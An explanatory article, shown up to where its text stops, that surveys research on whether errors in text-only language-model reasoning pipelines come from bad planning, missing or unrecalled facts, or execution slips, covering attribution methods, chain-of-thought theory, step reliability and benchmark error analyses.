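# Planning failures or missing knowledge and tools: what causes errors in text-only language-model reasoning

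## What a text-only pipeline is and how its errors are assigned a cause

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it. Training on a large body of text sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and anything it states about the world without outside help comes from those parameters. A model can answer a hard question immediately or write out its working first. Researchers call this working a *chain of thought*, and many models produce one when asked to reason step by step. A *reasoning model* is trained to write long chains of thought before answering, usually with checks and changes of direction.

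Engineers often link several model calls to solve longer problems. In a *text-only pipeline*, the calls exchange only text and have no access to a search engine, a database, a code interpreter or an environment to act on. The smallest such pipeline is a single call. In a simple version with several calls, the first call reads the problem and writes a plan, which lists the subgoals (intermediate results to reach) and their order. Further calls solve the subgoals, and a last call combines the partial results.

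*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind, built by prompting one model, Llama 3 70B. Each call that solves a part receives only the description of that part, so the planning call must include everything the solver will need in that description. In one test, the model had to pick a given letter from each word in a list and join the letters. When the prompts included worked examples of the same task, splitting the list began to beat rival prompting methods only when the list reached a length somewhere between 20 and 50 words. In a common failure, an error in one part carried over into the merged answer, although the model was invited to fix any mistakes when merging.

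A *tool* is anything outside the model that returns information or a computed result. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tools that perceive (a clock, a weather service), tools that act (posting to a website) and tools that compute (a calculator). A search engine both perceives and computes. In the formal definitions in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a model with only chain of thought writes thoughts and an answer, while a model with tools can also write a command. An outside mechanism runs the command, and the result joins the text that the model reads next. In a text-only pipeline, the models write everything after the user's prompt.

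### One question, four failures

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a question short enough to show each kind of failure: which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city? The paper's plan has three subgoals: list the founding members, name the capital of each, and pick the northernmost. The founders are usually counted as Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The two northernmost capitals are Berlin, at about 52.5 degrees north, and Amsterdam, at about 52.4, so the answer is Germany. The failures below are hypothetical.

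Suppose the plan starts with "list the members of the European Union". The solving calls produce a correct list of today's members and their capitals, the last call picks Helsinki, and the pipeline answers Finland. Every step after the plan's first line is correct, so this is a planning error, specifically a wrong subgoal.

Even with the right plan and the right facts, the pipeline can make an error in its last call. One possible error is an invalid inference, such as concluding that Amsterdam is the northernmost of the six because it lies north of Brussels, Paris and Rome, without comparing it with Berlin. Another is a miscalculation, such as making that comparison but ranking 52.37 above 52.52. Both are execution errors, which are wrong steps within a sound plan.

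In the third case, the model's parameters don't contain Berlin's latitude, and it writes "51 degrees". It then makes the comparison correctly, but its answer, the Netherlands, is wrong because of the missing fact. In the fourth case, the trace (the written record of the model's steps) contains the same "51 degrees", but the model gives the right figure when asked only for Berlin's latitude. The model had the fact but didn't recall it while answering the original question.

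A reader of the trace could not tell the third case from the fourth. Asking the model directly helps, but Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a wrong answer does not prove the model lacks the fact. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. To test whether a model stores a fact, they give it the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact and ask it to complete the statement or answer a question about it, with no chain of thought. To test recall, they ask four questions, in two directions and two phrasings, and require mostly right answers to every one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. These facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are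 likely to favour in training, so the stored share may well be lower for specialist material.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) classify failures differently in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They separate failures that are fundamental to the models' architecture, failures in particular applications, and inconsistency under small changes of wording. A planning error could fall into any of these categories, so percentages from one scheme do not apply to another.

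### Why "no tool" is not a fifth error

The pipeline had no tools for any question, including those it got right, so lack of a tool does not belong on the list of causes.

Different tools also fix different errors. A program that sorts six latitudes will not rank 52.37 above 52.52, so code execution removes the miscalculation, but it does not correct a plan that lists the wrong countries. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in word problems, running a program takes the arithmetic away from the model but does not guarantee that the model translated the problem into the right program. Search can supply Berlin's latitude, whether the model lacked the figure or had it but failed to produce it.

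An environment also provides information that no text contains, such as whether it is raining in Utrecht now or what a piece of equipment does when someone switches it on. A pipeline without tools cannot find these things out, however well it plans. No amount of extra training text would supply this information, although classifying the resulting failures as missing facts would still be defensible.

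### Labelling and intervention

*Labelling* means reading the trace of a failed attempt and assigning the failure a cause. *Intervention* means supplying one thing the model may have lacked (a correct plan, the needed facts or a tool), rerunning the problems and counting how many failures disappear. Published breakdowns of failures into categories such as planning and calculation errors come mostly from labelling, since it needs only the traces.

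Labelling an error's cause from the trace assumes that the trace reflects what produced the answer. Cai and colleagues caution that a chain of thought can reveal parts of the process without being a faithful record of it, and that one symptom can have several causes. Labelling also assumes that each failure has one cause that competent readers will agree on. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures in systems of cooperating models, agreement between independent annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.72 on which component caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did.

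*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a widely used set of error labels. The original annotators had marked the "decisive error" in each log, meaning the earliest step where a correct action would have made the attempt succeed. Ma and colleagues re-read 29 cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14 the system had made several separate attempts, each with its own mistake, and in seven they could find no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. The logs were long and came from web-browsing systems, so a short text-only trace should be easier to read. But reasoning models also abandon one approach and start another within a single answer, so a text-only trace can contain several attempts too. A more basic problem is that annotators only predict that correcting the marked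 step would have led to success, and labelling does not test that prediction.

Intervention does test it, but relies on other assumptions. One is that the supplied ingredient is correct and contributes nothing else. Madhwal and colleagues checked every plan by hand before giving it to the models, so that any remaining errors had to be in fact or execution. Facts are harder to isolate. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, asked models for lists of three to ten facts drawn from Wikipedia tables. The best model without extended reasoning scored below 37 per cent on a measure that penalises both omissions and inventions, and supplying the source page raised every model's score substantially. They conclude that models can organise facts but struggle to retrieve them. That is a fair reading, but the page also lists the candidates in rows, which does part of the planning for the model,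 and the result does not show whether the models lacked the facts or failed to recall them.

A second assumption is that the gain comes from the content of the help and not from the interruption. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*. They inserted one of three things into failed chains of thought from eight small and mid-sized reasoning models: a nudge such as "Wait, is that correct?", a relevant hint that did not reveal the answer, or a hint written for an unrelated problem. At points from which the model had failed to reach the right answer in all eight tries, the unrelated hint did little, the nudge helped modestly and the relevant hint helped much more. Lee and colleagues call these points knowledge bottlenecks. That name is slightly too strong, since a model stuck on a bad plan would also fail all eight times, and a relevant hint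 may show it a better route as well as a fact. Larger models generally made better use of the hints, so a small gain from supplied facts may mean that the model could not use them.

The same control also accounts for chance. Models sample their words partly at random, so a model that fails a problem sometimes solves it on a second run with nothing changed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, therefore first reruns the unchanged step to measure how much the outcome varies on its own.

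Outside help can also introduce errors. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) reports the effect of giving another model's plans to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it in order. With the plans, the model got wrong between 8 and 55 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the plans corrected three answers for each one they made wrong. A net gain in accuracy does not show how many answers changed in each direction. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found the same effect in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), when they paid people to correct the output of each part of a three-part image-captioning system. In one case, removing a wrongly detected object from the first part's list made the final caption worse.

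### Why the share of errors due to planning has no single value

Even a clean intervention does not give a simple percentage. In an invented example, a pipeline attempts 100 problems under four conditions, and the figures are averages over many runs.

| What the pipeline receives | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 50 |
| A correct plan | 60 |
| The needed facts | 65 |
| A correct plan and the needed facts | 90 |

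Supplying the plan solves 10 more problems if it comes before the facts and 25 more if it comes after them. Planning therefore accounts for either 20 or 50 per cent of the original 50 failures, and both figures are correct. Likewise, supplying the facts solves 15 more problems if they come first and 30 more if they come second. The total gain is 40 problems in either order.

The cause is a group of problems that need both the plan and the facts. If help never turns a right answer wrong, the plan alone or the facts alone can rescue at most 25 of the 40 problems, so at least 15 can be rescued only by supplying both. In each of those 15, no single step meets the definition of a decisive error, because correcting one step leaves the other fault in place. A labeller who must choose one cause will still choose one, and will tend to choose the plan under a rule that favours the earliest error.

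Epidemiologists face the same problem. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) describe how the share of strokes due to high blood pressure depends on which other risk factors one imagines removing first. Epidemiologists usually average over every possible order. Shah does the same for steps in a failed run, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. In the invented example, this assigns 17.5 problems to the plan and 22.5 to the facts. These numbers sum to the total gain, but 17.5 is not the gain from supplying the plan, whether before or after the facts.

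How much this matters in practice varies. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: a planning instruction, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, adding self-review to tools lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. Each score came from a single run of 100 questions. A formula that gave each addition a fixed value explained 92 per cent of the variation in the smaller model's scores, so most of the effects there were close to additive. Averaged over all combinations, the planning instruction slightly lowered the smaller model's scores. This doesn't show that its plans were good, because an instruction to plan doesn't guarantee a correct plan.

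### Would search help a pipeline that plans badly?

When a pipeline's failures come mostly from planning, a search engine or a database may not be worth adding. Neither would have helped the pipeline that answered Finland, because even a perfect database would have returned the latitude of Helsinki and confirmed the wrong answer.

Other cases are less clear, because planning includes deciding what to find out, and a plan can go wrong when the model lacks the fact that would have shown the need. A planner with no record that the Union has grown since its founding has no reason to separate founders from later members, and a single search might correct this. Search also depends on the plan, because some step has to request the latitudes of those six capitals. In the invented example, supplying the needed facts fixes 15 problems under the pipeline's own plans and 30 under correct ones. A real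 search engine would probably fix fewer, because it returns only results for the queries the model writes.

Whether to add a tool also depends on the kind of task. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) divides tasks into those that strictly require tools, those that a model's stored knowledge already covers, and those that mix the two. If a task strictly requires a tool, the share of planning errors does not affect the decision. For mixed tasks, direct evidence comes from comparing the same model on the same problems with and without search, first using the model's own plans and then using correct ones.

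## What theory says about reasoning without tools

When a pipeline needs tools is partly a mathematical question. The answer depends on whether a text-only model can do the computation at all, how likely it is to finish a long computation without an error, and whether the prompt or parameters contain the information needed for the answer. A longer chain of thought largely removes the limit on what the model can compute, but it adds chances for error and doesn't supply missing information.

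### Computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token use information from the tokens before it. The model runs through all its layers once for each token it writes. The number of layers doesn't grow with the problem, so a model that answers immediately uses the same number for a formula with three nested brackets as for one with three thousand.

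Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve problems that split into parts it can handle in parallel, such as counting votes, but probably not problems in which each step needs the result of the one before. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems behind this claim. If a transformer answers without a chain of thought, and the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using logic gates and majority votes. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has fixed depth too.

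Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used integers modulo a prime to keep every number to one token. They also assumed that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe this, but nobody had proved it when they wrote. Under that assumption, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial growth in width, there is a problem size beyond which no such transformer can always answer correctly straight away.

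A transformer with five layers and constant width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out its steps. It does one operation, copies out the shortened expression and repeats. The proof constructs this transformer by hand, using attention to copy and a lookup table to do each operation. The earlier limit doesn't apply because each written token goes back in as input, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the working. When Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on these and two similar tasks, those that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60 per cent, while those shown step-by-step solutions learned the tasks.

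A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and any algorithm can run on one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that for any Turing machine that finishes in *t* steps, where *t* grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, some transformer can reproduce the run by writing *t* tokens and then the output. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer adds up the past moves and looks for the last token that records a write there. With polynomially many tokens, such transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A number of tokens that grows only logarithmically adds little to what transformers can solve without them.

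The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered layer design. Later proofs need weaker assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof for the softmax attention that real models use, provided the chain of thought has no length limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that *T* written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve, even when the transformer's numbers have constant precision.

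In principle, a text-only model doesn't need a calculator. Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products and some additions, and a model can write them all down. But the theorems only establish that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their construction does not imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps this way. The construction also has the algorithm built in, so the results are about executing a correct plan. They leave open whether a model can find the right algorithm for a problem it has not seen.

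Memory matters as well as the length of the reasoning. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that the context window (the text a model can read at once) has to grow only with the memory a computation uses, not its running time. This is encouraging for pipelines that pass a short summary of the current state from call to call. *To Infinity and Beyond* proves that when the number of likely answers grows without limit, as it does when adding ever longer random numbers, a model with fixed memory fails beyond some problem size, however long its chain of thought. Such a model has finitely many internal states, so it cannot produce enough different outputs. The result covers several alternatives to the transformer, and transformers whose attention reaches back only a fixed distance. The limit goes away if the model can repeatedly read from and write to an external memory.

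### Working within a token budget

Real models have to finish within a limited number of tokens. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares a model that can run code with one that can only write text, under the same token budget. A program can check every number up to ten million with a loop of a few dozen tokens, whereas a text-only model must write out each check. The paper proves that for any budget, there is a problem size at which the text-only model can no longer carry out some strategy that the model with code still can. The proof assumes only that the written-out version gets longer as the problem grows, while the program stays short.

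Lin and Xu's theorem favors tools when a short program can replace a long calculation in text, but this advantage has two limits. First, the program's input must also be short. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, and Lin and Xu count the prompt as part of the budget, so the program has an advantage only if the coefficients are in a file or come from a formula. Second, the theorem compares strategies, so it doesn't rule out reaching the same answer another way. A text-only model that cannot add the integers up to ten million one at a time can multiply 10,000,000 by 10,000,001 and halve the result. The theorem does establish that, beyond a certain size, a text-only model cannot use brute force and needs a cleverer plan or a tool.

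Their experiment suggests that this matters in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use a Python interpreter while reasoning, and tested it on 512 very hard competition problems with 256 attempts at each. Of the 512 problems, 15.4 per cent were solved only by the model with code, and 1.8 per cent only by the text-only model. On the problems least suited to computation, the model with code was ahead by about 9 per cent. The paper describes the model with code as trained by reinforcement learning and the text-only one simply as Qwen3 8B, so extra training may account for some of the gap.

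In the traces, the model sometimes used Python only for awkward arithmetic, but it also turned abstract problems into searches over many cases and tested conjectures numerically before trying to prove them. Code can therefore change the model's plan as well as prevent miscalculations, so comparing results with and without code measures both effects together.

### Reliability

A model that can carry out every step may still make a mistake in one of them. Suppose a solution has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and the answer is right only if every step is. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, the chance of three is *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on:

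success = *pⁿ*

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *k* disks takes 2ᵏ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
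| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same formula and shows that success is at most e^(−εn), where ε is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. Success therefore drops to about 37 per cent after 1/ε steps, or 1,000 steps at 99.9 per cent accuracy. To solve the ten-disk puzzle half the time, a model can average no more than one error in about 1,500 moves. For 20 disks, which take more than a million moves, the limit is one error in about 1.5 million.

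The formula's result depends heavily on what counts as a step. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to versions that treat every token as a separate risk. They argue that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If they are right, *n* should be the number of decisive points in a solution, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens.

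Independence is an assumption too, and dropping it can change the answer a lot. If we know only that each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 1,023 steps right could be anything from 0 to 99.9 per cent. It is 99.9 per cent if the errors all fall in the same runs, for example because the model misremembers the rules in one run out of a thousand and gets every move in that run wrong, and zero if every run contains at least one error. For 100 steps the range is only 90 to 99.9 per cent, so the table's figure for 100 steps is close to the worst case.

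The chance that a run has no errors always equals the product of each step's chance of being right *given that all earlier steps were right*. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) sets out the calculation this way. If one error makes the next more likely, the chance of an error-free run doesn't change, because the run already contains an error. This correlation matters only when the model can recover from errors.

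A flawless run becomes less likely if the error rate rises as the working gets longer. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose that the rate rises linearly, starting at ε₀ and increasing by *c* at each step. The chance of *m* correct steps is then at most exp(−*m*ε₀ − *cm*(*m*+1)/2), and the proof multiplies the step probabilities without assuming independence. With their fitted *c* of about 0.001, the rise alone would limit the chance of 60 correct steps to 16 per cent. They attribute the rise to attention becoming more diffuse as text accumulates, but find that this accounts for only about a tenth of the increase the formula requires. They also fitted the curve to final accuracy on puzzles in which the model had to find the operations as well as track their effects, so some of the apparent execution error may be bad planning. If the rise comes from accumulating text,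 splitting the work into calls that each receive only the current state should help.

Error correction changes the calculation more than any of this. If a model repairs nine errors in ten and never spoils a correct step, a per-move accuracy of 0.999 becomes 0.9999, and the chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle rises from 36 to 90 per cent. Alternatively, a pipeline could have the model choose each move three times and keep the majority choice. If errors are independent, at least two of the three choices are wrong about three times in a million, which gives a 99.7 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used step-by-step voting of this kind to complete the 20-disk version.

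Voting removes random slips but not repeated ones, because a model that misremembers a rule will make the same wrong move in every attempt. Checking moves against the rules has a similar weakness, since it catches an illegal Hanoi move but not a legal move in the wrong direction. But the assumption that every step must be right can also be too strict. The goal can be reached from every legal position in the puzzle, so a wrong legal move wastes time but makes the solution fail only if it has to be the shortest one. How well models correct themselves unprompted has to be measured. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found final accuracy 40 per cent lower when the first reasoning step was wrong.

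### Information

The output of a text-only pipeline depends only on its prompt, its parameters and the random choices made while sampling words. If none of these carries any information about a fact, the model can only guess. With a thousand equally likely answers, it will be right one time in a thousand on average, however many calls the pipeline makes, because each call can only rework what the earlier ones had. For a model trained last year, such facts include last night's football score, a patient's latest blood test result and the current weather in Utrecht.

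Lin and Xu's theorem concerns a box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and repeats that string whenever the input recurs. A model that can query the box gets the string, while one that can't has a 2⁻ᵐ chance of guessing it, or about one in a million for 20 bits. Lin and Xu present the box as an idealisation of practical hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a scrambled string. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a text-only model could work through step by step. A short input takes more than 2,000 simple operations, so at 99.9 per cent accuracy for each, the model would finish correctly about one time in ten. The difficulty with a real hash function is therefore reliability. The theorem better fits cases like the hospital record, where the model lacks the information it needs.

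Most facts a model lacks are at least partly predictable. It can estimate Berlin's latitude from what it has stored about Hamburg and Munich, and it can use axioms it has stored to derive a theorem it has never seen. Reasoning can supply whatever follows from the prompt and the parameters, so the hard limit applies only to information that does not follow from them.

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) study how many facts a model's parameters can hold. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A type of model can learn a family of fact collections if, for every collection in the family, some setting of its parameters recalls every value correctly. They prove that this requires the number of parameters to grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.

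The proof is a counting argument. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. If there are more possible collections of facts than settings, some collection has no setting that reproduces it. So *bP* must be at least the number of bits needed to write the facts down. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each invented person had a birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100). Specifying one person therefore takes about 31 bits, or about 8 per fact. They cite an estimate that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice, which would mean about four parameters per fact. The small transformers they trained needed about eight parameters per fact to recall 95 per cent of the facts.

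By the same arithmetic, an 8-billion-parameter model that stored nothing else could hold about two billion such facts, so the bound will rarely limit what a model can know about any one subject. But a model of fixed size can't store every private record and every product listing. Better training doesn't remove the bound either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that more efficient training can shrink the share of parameters that a model uses for language and reasoning skills, but not the information content of the facts.

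*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its dimension (the length of the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens). The paper attributes earlier findings that capacity grows linearly with parameter count to too little training and tuning. Its result is compatible with the counting argument because dimension is not the same as parameter count. If the facts are arbitrary and the precision is fixed, storing more facts still requires more parameters, for example in a table with an entry for every name.

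Facts that follow patterns take fewer parameters to store. As Houliston and colleagues made members of a family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to reach the same recall. The bound also applies only to storage. It does not cover failures to recall facts the model has stored, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common.

The paper's second theorem shows that a single transformer with at most eight layers can recall every fact in any collection if it can query a database. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values. The proof again builds the model by hand. The model identifies the attribute in the question, writes the matching query, copies the name across and then copies the returned value into the answer. In the experiments, the number of parameters needed by models with a database stopped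 growing at about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts the models memorised the answers, and with more they learned a general rule for writing queries, which also worked on databases they had never seen.

The contrast holds, but the setting favours the database. The theorem assumes that the database is correct and that every question follows a fixed template. Like the Turing machine results, it doesn't show that training will find the solution. More importantly, every question names both the person and the attribute, so the model never has to work out what to look up, as it would for the question about the northernmost founding capital.

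## What labelled failure records show

Evidence on how text-only pipelines fail in practice comes largely from labelled traces, and the published counts disagree widely. In one study, researchers attributed 6.5 per cent of failures to planning. In another, the figure could be as high as 85 per cent, depending on which categories are included. The models and tasks differ, but much of the gap comes from what each group counts as planning.

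### Word problems, 2023 and 2024

Part of the case for making models plan explicitly comes from a small error analysis in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 100 random GSM8K problems to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old, and told it to think step by step. It got 46 wrong. The researchers sorted the errors into miscalculations, missing steps and "semantic misunderstanding", a broad category that includes misread problems and incoherent reasoning. They then tried two other prompts on the same problems. One told the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. The other added detailed instructions, such as listing the variables and their values and paying attention to calculation.

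| Prompt | Miscalculation | Missing step | Misunderstanding | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| Plan, then solve | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| Plan, with detailed instructions | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

Among the 46 failures, miscalculations made up 15 per cent, missing steps 26 per cent and misunderstandings 59 per cent. These figures differ from the percentages in the paper, which are not shares of the failures.

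The planning prompts reduced missing-step errors from 12 to 7 but left the number of misunderstandings unchanged, a limitation that Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The drop of five is also small. If the prompt had no effect and five problems changed category by chance, all five would move in the same direction one time in sixteen. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the more detailed planning prompt raised accuracy from 56.4 to 59.3 per cent, less than half the gain in the sample. A prompt that told the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem, without mentioning a plan, lowered accuracy to 50.5 per cent. So the wording of a prompt could matter more than the instruction to plan.

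Repetition helped much more than planning. Taking the most common of the model's ten answers to each problem raised accuracy with the step-by-step prompt from 56.4 to 70.7 per cent. Only 7 of the 100 sampled problems failed through miscalculation, so voting probably corrected some missing steps and misunderstandings too. A model that misreads a problem once but reads it correctly in most other attempts is able to understand it, so labelling one attempt a misunderstanding doesn't show that the model lacks that ability.

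*Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) draws a different conclusion from the same three categories. It argues that earlier work concentrated on miscalculations and missing steps and neglected misunderstanding, which it calls the main factor limiting performance. Whether misunderstandings count as planning errors depends on how planning is defined. Many could be if planning includes choosing subgoals, because a model that sets out to find the wrong quantity has chosen a wrong subgoal, like the pipeline that listed today's members of the European Union instead of the founders.

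*Masked Thought* (2024) uses stricter definitions from earlier work on chains of thought. An error counts as a calculator error only if applying a calculator to the model's equations would make the whole chain correct, and as a missing step only if adding one step would repair the chain. GPT-4 read the traces and judged which repair would work, but nobody tested the repairs. The paper's training method, which hides parts of the reasoning steps from the model while it learns, reduced misunderstandings and incoherent chains by GPT-4's count, while the share of some smaller errors rose. The paper suggests that a model that understands the question gets far enough to make smaller mistakes. If so, a rising share of miscalculations can be a sign of progress.

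The results depend on the task as much as on the definitions. In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several problem sets. GPT-4 then sorted the model's wrong answers on GSM8K, AQUA (multiple-choice algebra problems) and MATH (competition problems) into five categories, none of them called planning, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

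| Error, as a percentage of test problems | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the wrong information from the question | 34.5 | 25.6 | 27.3 |
| Illogical step | 16.2 | 19.5 | 23.1 |
| Miscalculation | 8.0 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 4.1 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Misapplied mathematical knowledge | 0.2 | 2.8 | 20.3 |

The percentages are rough. The GSM8K column adds up to 63, close to the 62 per cent of problems that the model got wrong, but the MATH column adds up to almost 100, although the model got only 93.5 per cent wrong. Still, the difference in the last row is too large to be an accident of labelling. The model, labeller and categories were the same for both sets, yet misapplied knowledge rose from almost none of the school problems in GSM8K to a fifth of the competition problems in MATH. Wang, Caccia and colleagues explain that MATH requires theorems that the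 other sets don't.

They also taught the model to begin each reasoning step with a "planning token", a special symbol that marks the kind of step. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 38.2 to 40.0 per cent. The clearest change in the error labels was a drop in miscalculations, from 8.0 to 6.1 per cent on GSM8K, 12.6 to 9.4 on AQUA and 8.1 to 5.0 on MATH. Misunderstood questions became slightly more common on MATH. The method was designed to help with planning, but it mostly reduced an execution error, possibly because the extra tokens gave the model more room to compute.

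### Newer models and finer categories

The 6.5 per cent figure comes from Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025), *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*. Their method, ATAR, makes a model write one plan step, carry it out and then write the next. As the model works, ATAR strengthens its attention to the original question and the current plan step, especially when the model's confidence is low. They tested it on six open non-reasoning models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

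They then read 300 failures by hand, 50 from each of six benchmarks. Three benchmarks covered mathematics, two covered commonsense reasoning, and one combined logic and language puzzles.

| Cause | Share of 300 failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning error, such as a flawed deduction | 42% |
| Misunderstood problem | 30% |
| Miscalculation | 21.5% |
| Bad plan | 6.5% |

These shares depend on how the researchers sampled failures from each benchmark. Under ATAR, Llama 3.1 8B failed 16 per cent of problems in GSM8K and 60 per cent in T4D, which tests whether a model can predict what a character should do given what the characters believe, but each benchmark contributed 50 failures. Sampling in proportion to the number of failures would have given different overall shares.

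The categories also don't include missing facts, although one of the commonsense benchmarks, StrategyQA, depends on them, and Zhang and colleagues mention gaps in world knowledge when they discuss reasoning errors. The category for misunderstood problems can hide planning failures, because it includes cases in which the model misinterpreted what the question required, and a plan based on that misreading will be wrong too.

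Zhang and colleagues argue that the planning failures reflect hard problems, not a weakness of their method. As evidence, they report that a rival prompt, which asks the model to read the question again, solved only 2.3 per cent of "these specific cases". That figure cannot be right as stated, because planning failures made up about 20 of the 300 failures, so a single case would be about 5 per cent. If 2.3 per cent refers to all 300, the prompt solved about seven cases. That would be about a third of the planning failures, which would count against their argument.

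Better evidence that planning causes a small share of errors comes from tests with parts of the method switched off. On GSM8K, Phi-4-mini scored 84.5 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought, 78.8 when it alternated plan steps and actions, and 88.0 when the method also kept its attention on the question and the plan. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0, 79.0 and 83.9. Most of the gain came from the change to attention, which suggests that these models had more trouble following a plan than making one. However, the method also directs attention to the question while the model writes each plan step, so it may improve the plans too.

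The same experiments include a new test of the detailed planning prompt from 2023. Across the six models and six benchmarks, it did better than an ordinary chain of thought in 19 of 36 comparisons and worse in 17. On GSM8K, the source of the early evidence for the prompt, it helped five of the six models, mostly by a few points or less. On StrategyQA, it hurt four of the six.

Reasoning models fail differently, partly because researchers test them on harder problems. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They translated the problems into nine languages. For each language, they sampled 100 wrong answers that the model had reached by reasoning in English and 100 that it had reached by reasoning in the language of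 the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the most critical mistake in each answer.

When the model reasoned in English, 47.6 per cent of the failures were reasoning errors and 21.4 per cent were conceptual errors, meaning that the model lacked or misused a fact, formula or theorem. Misread problems and miscalculations made up another 30 per cent, and output failures, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7 per cent. Planning errors have no separate figure because the definition of a reasoning error includes an "incorrect plan built from correct concepts".

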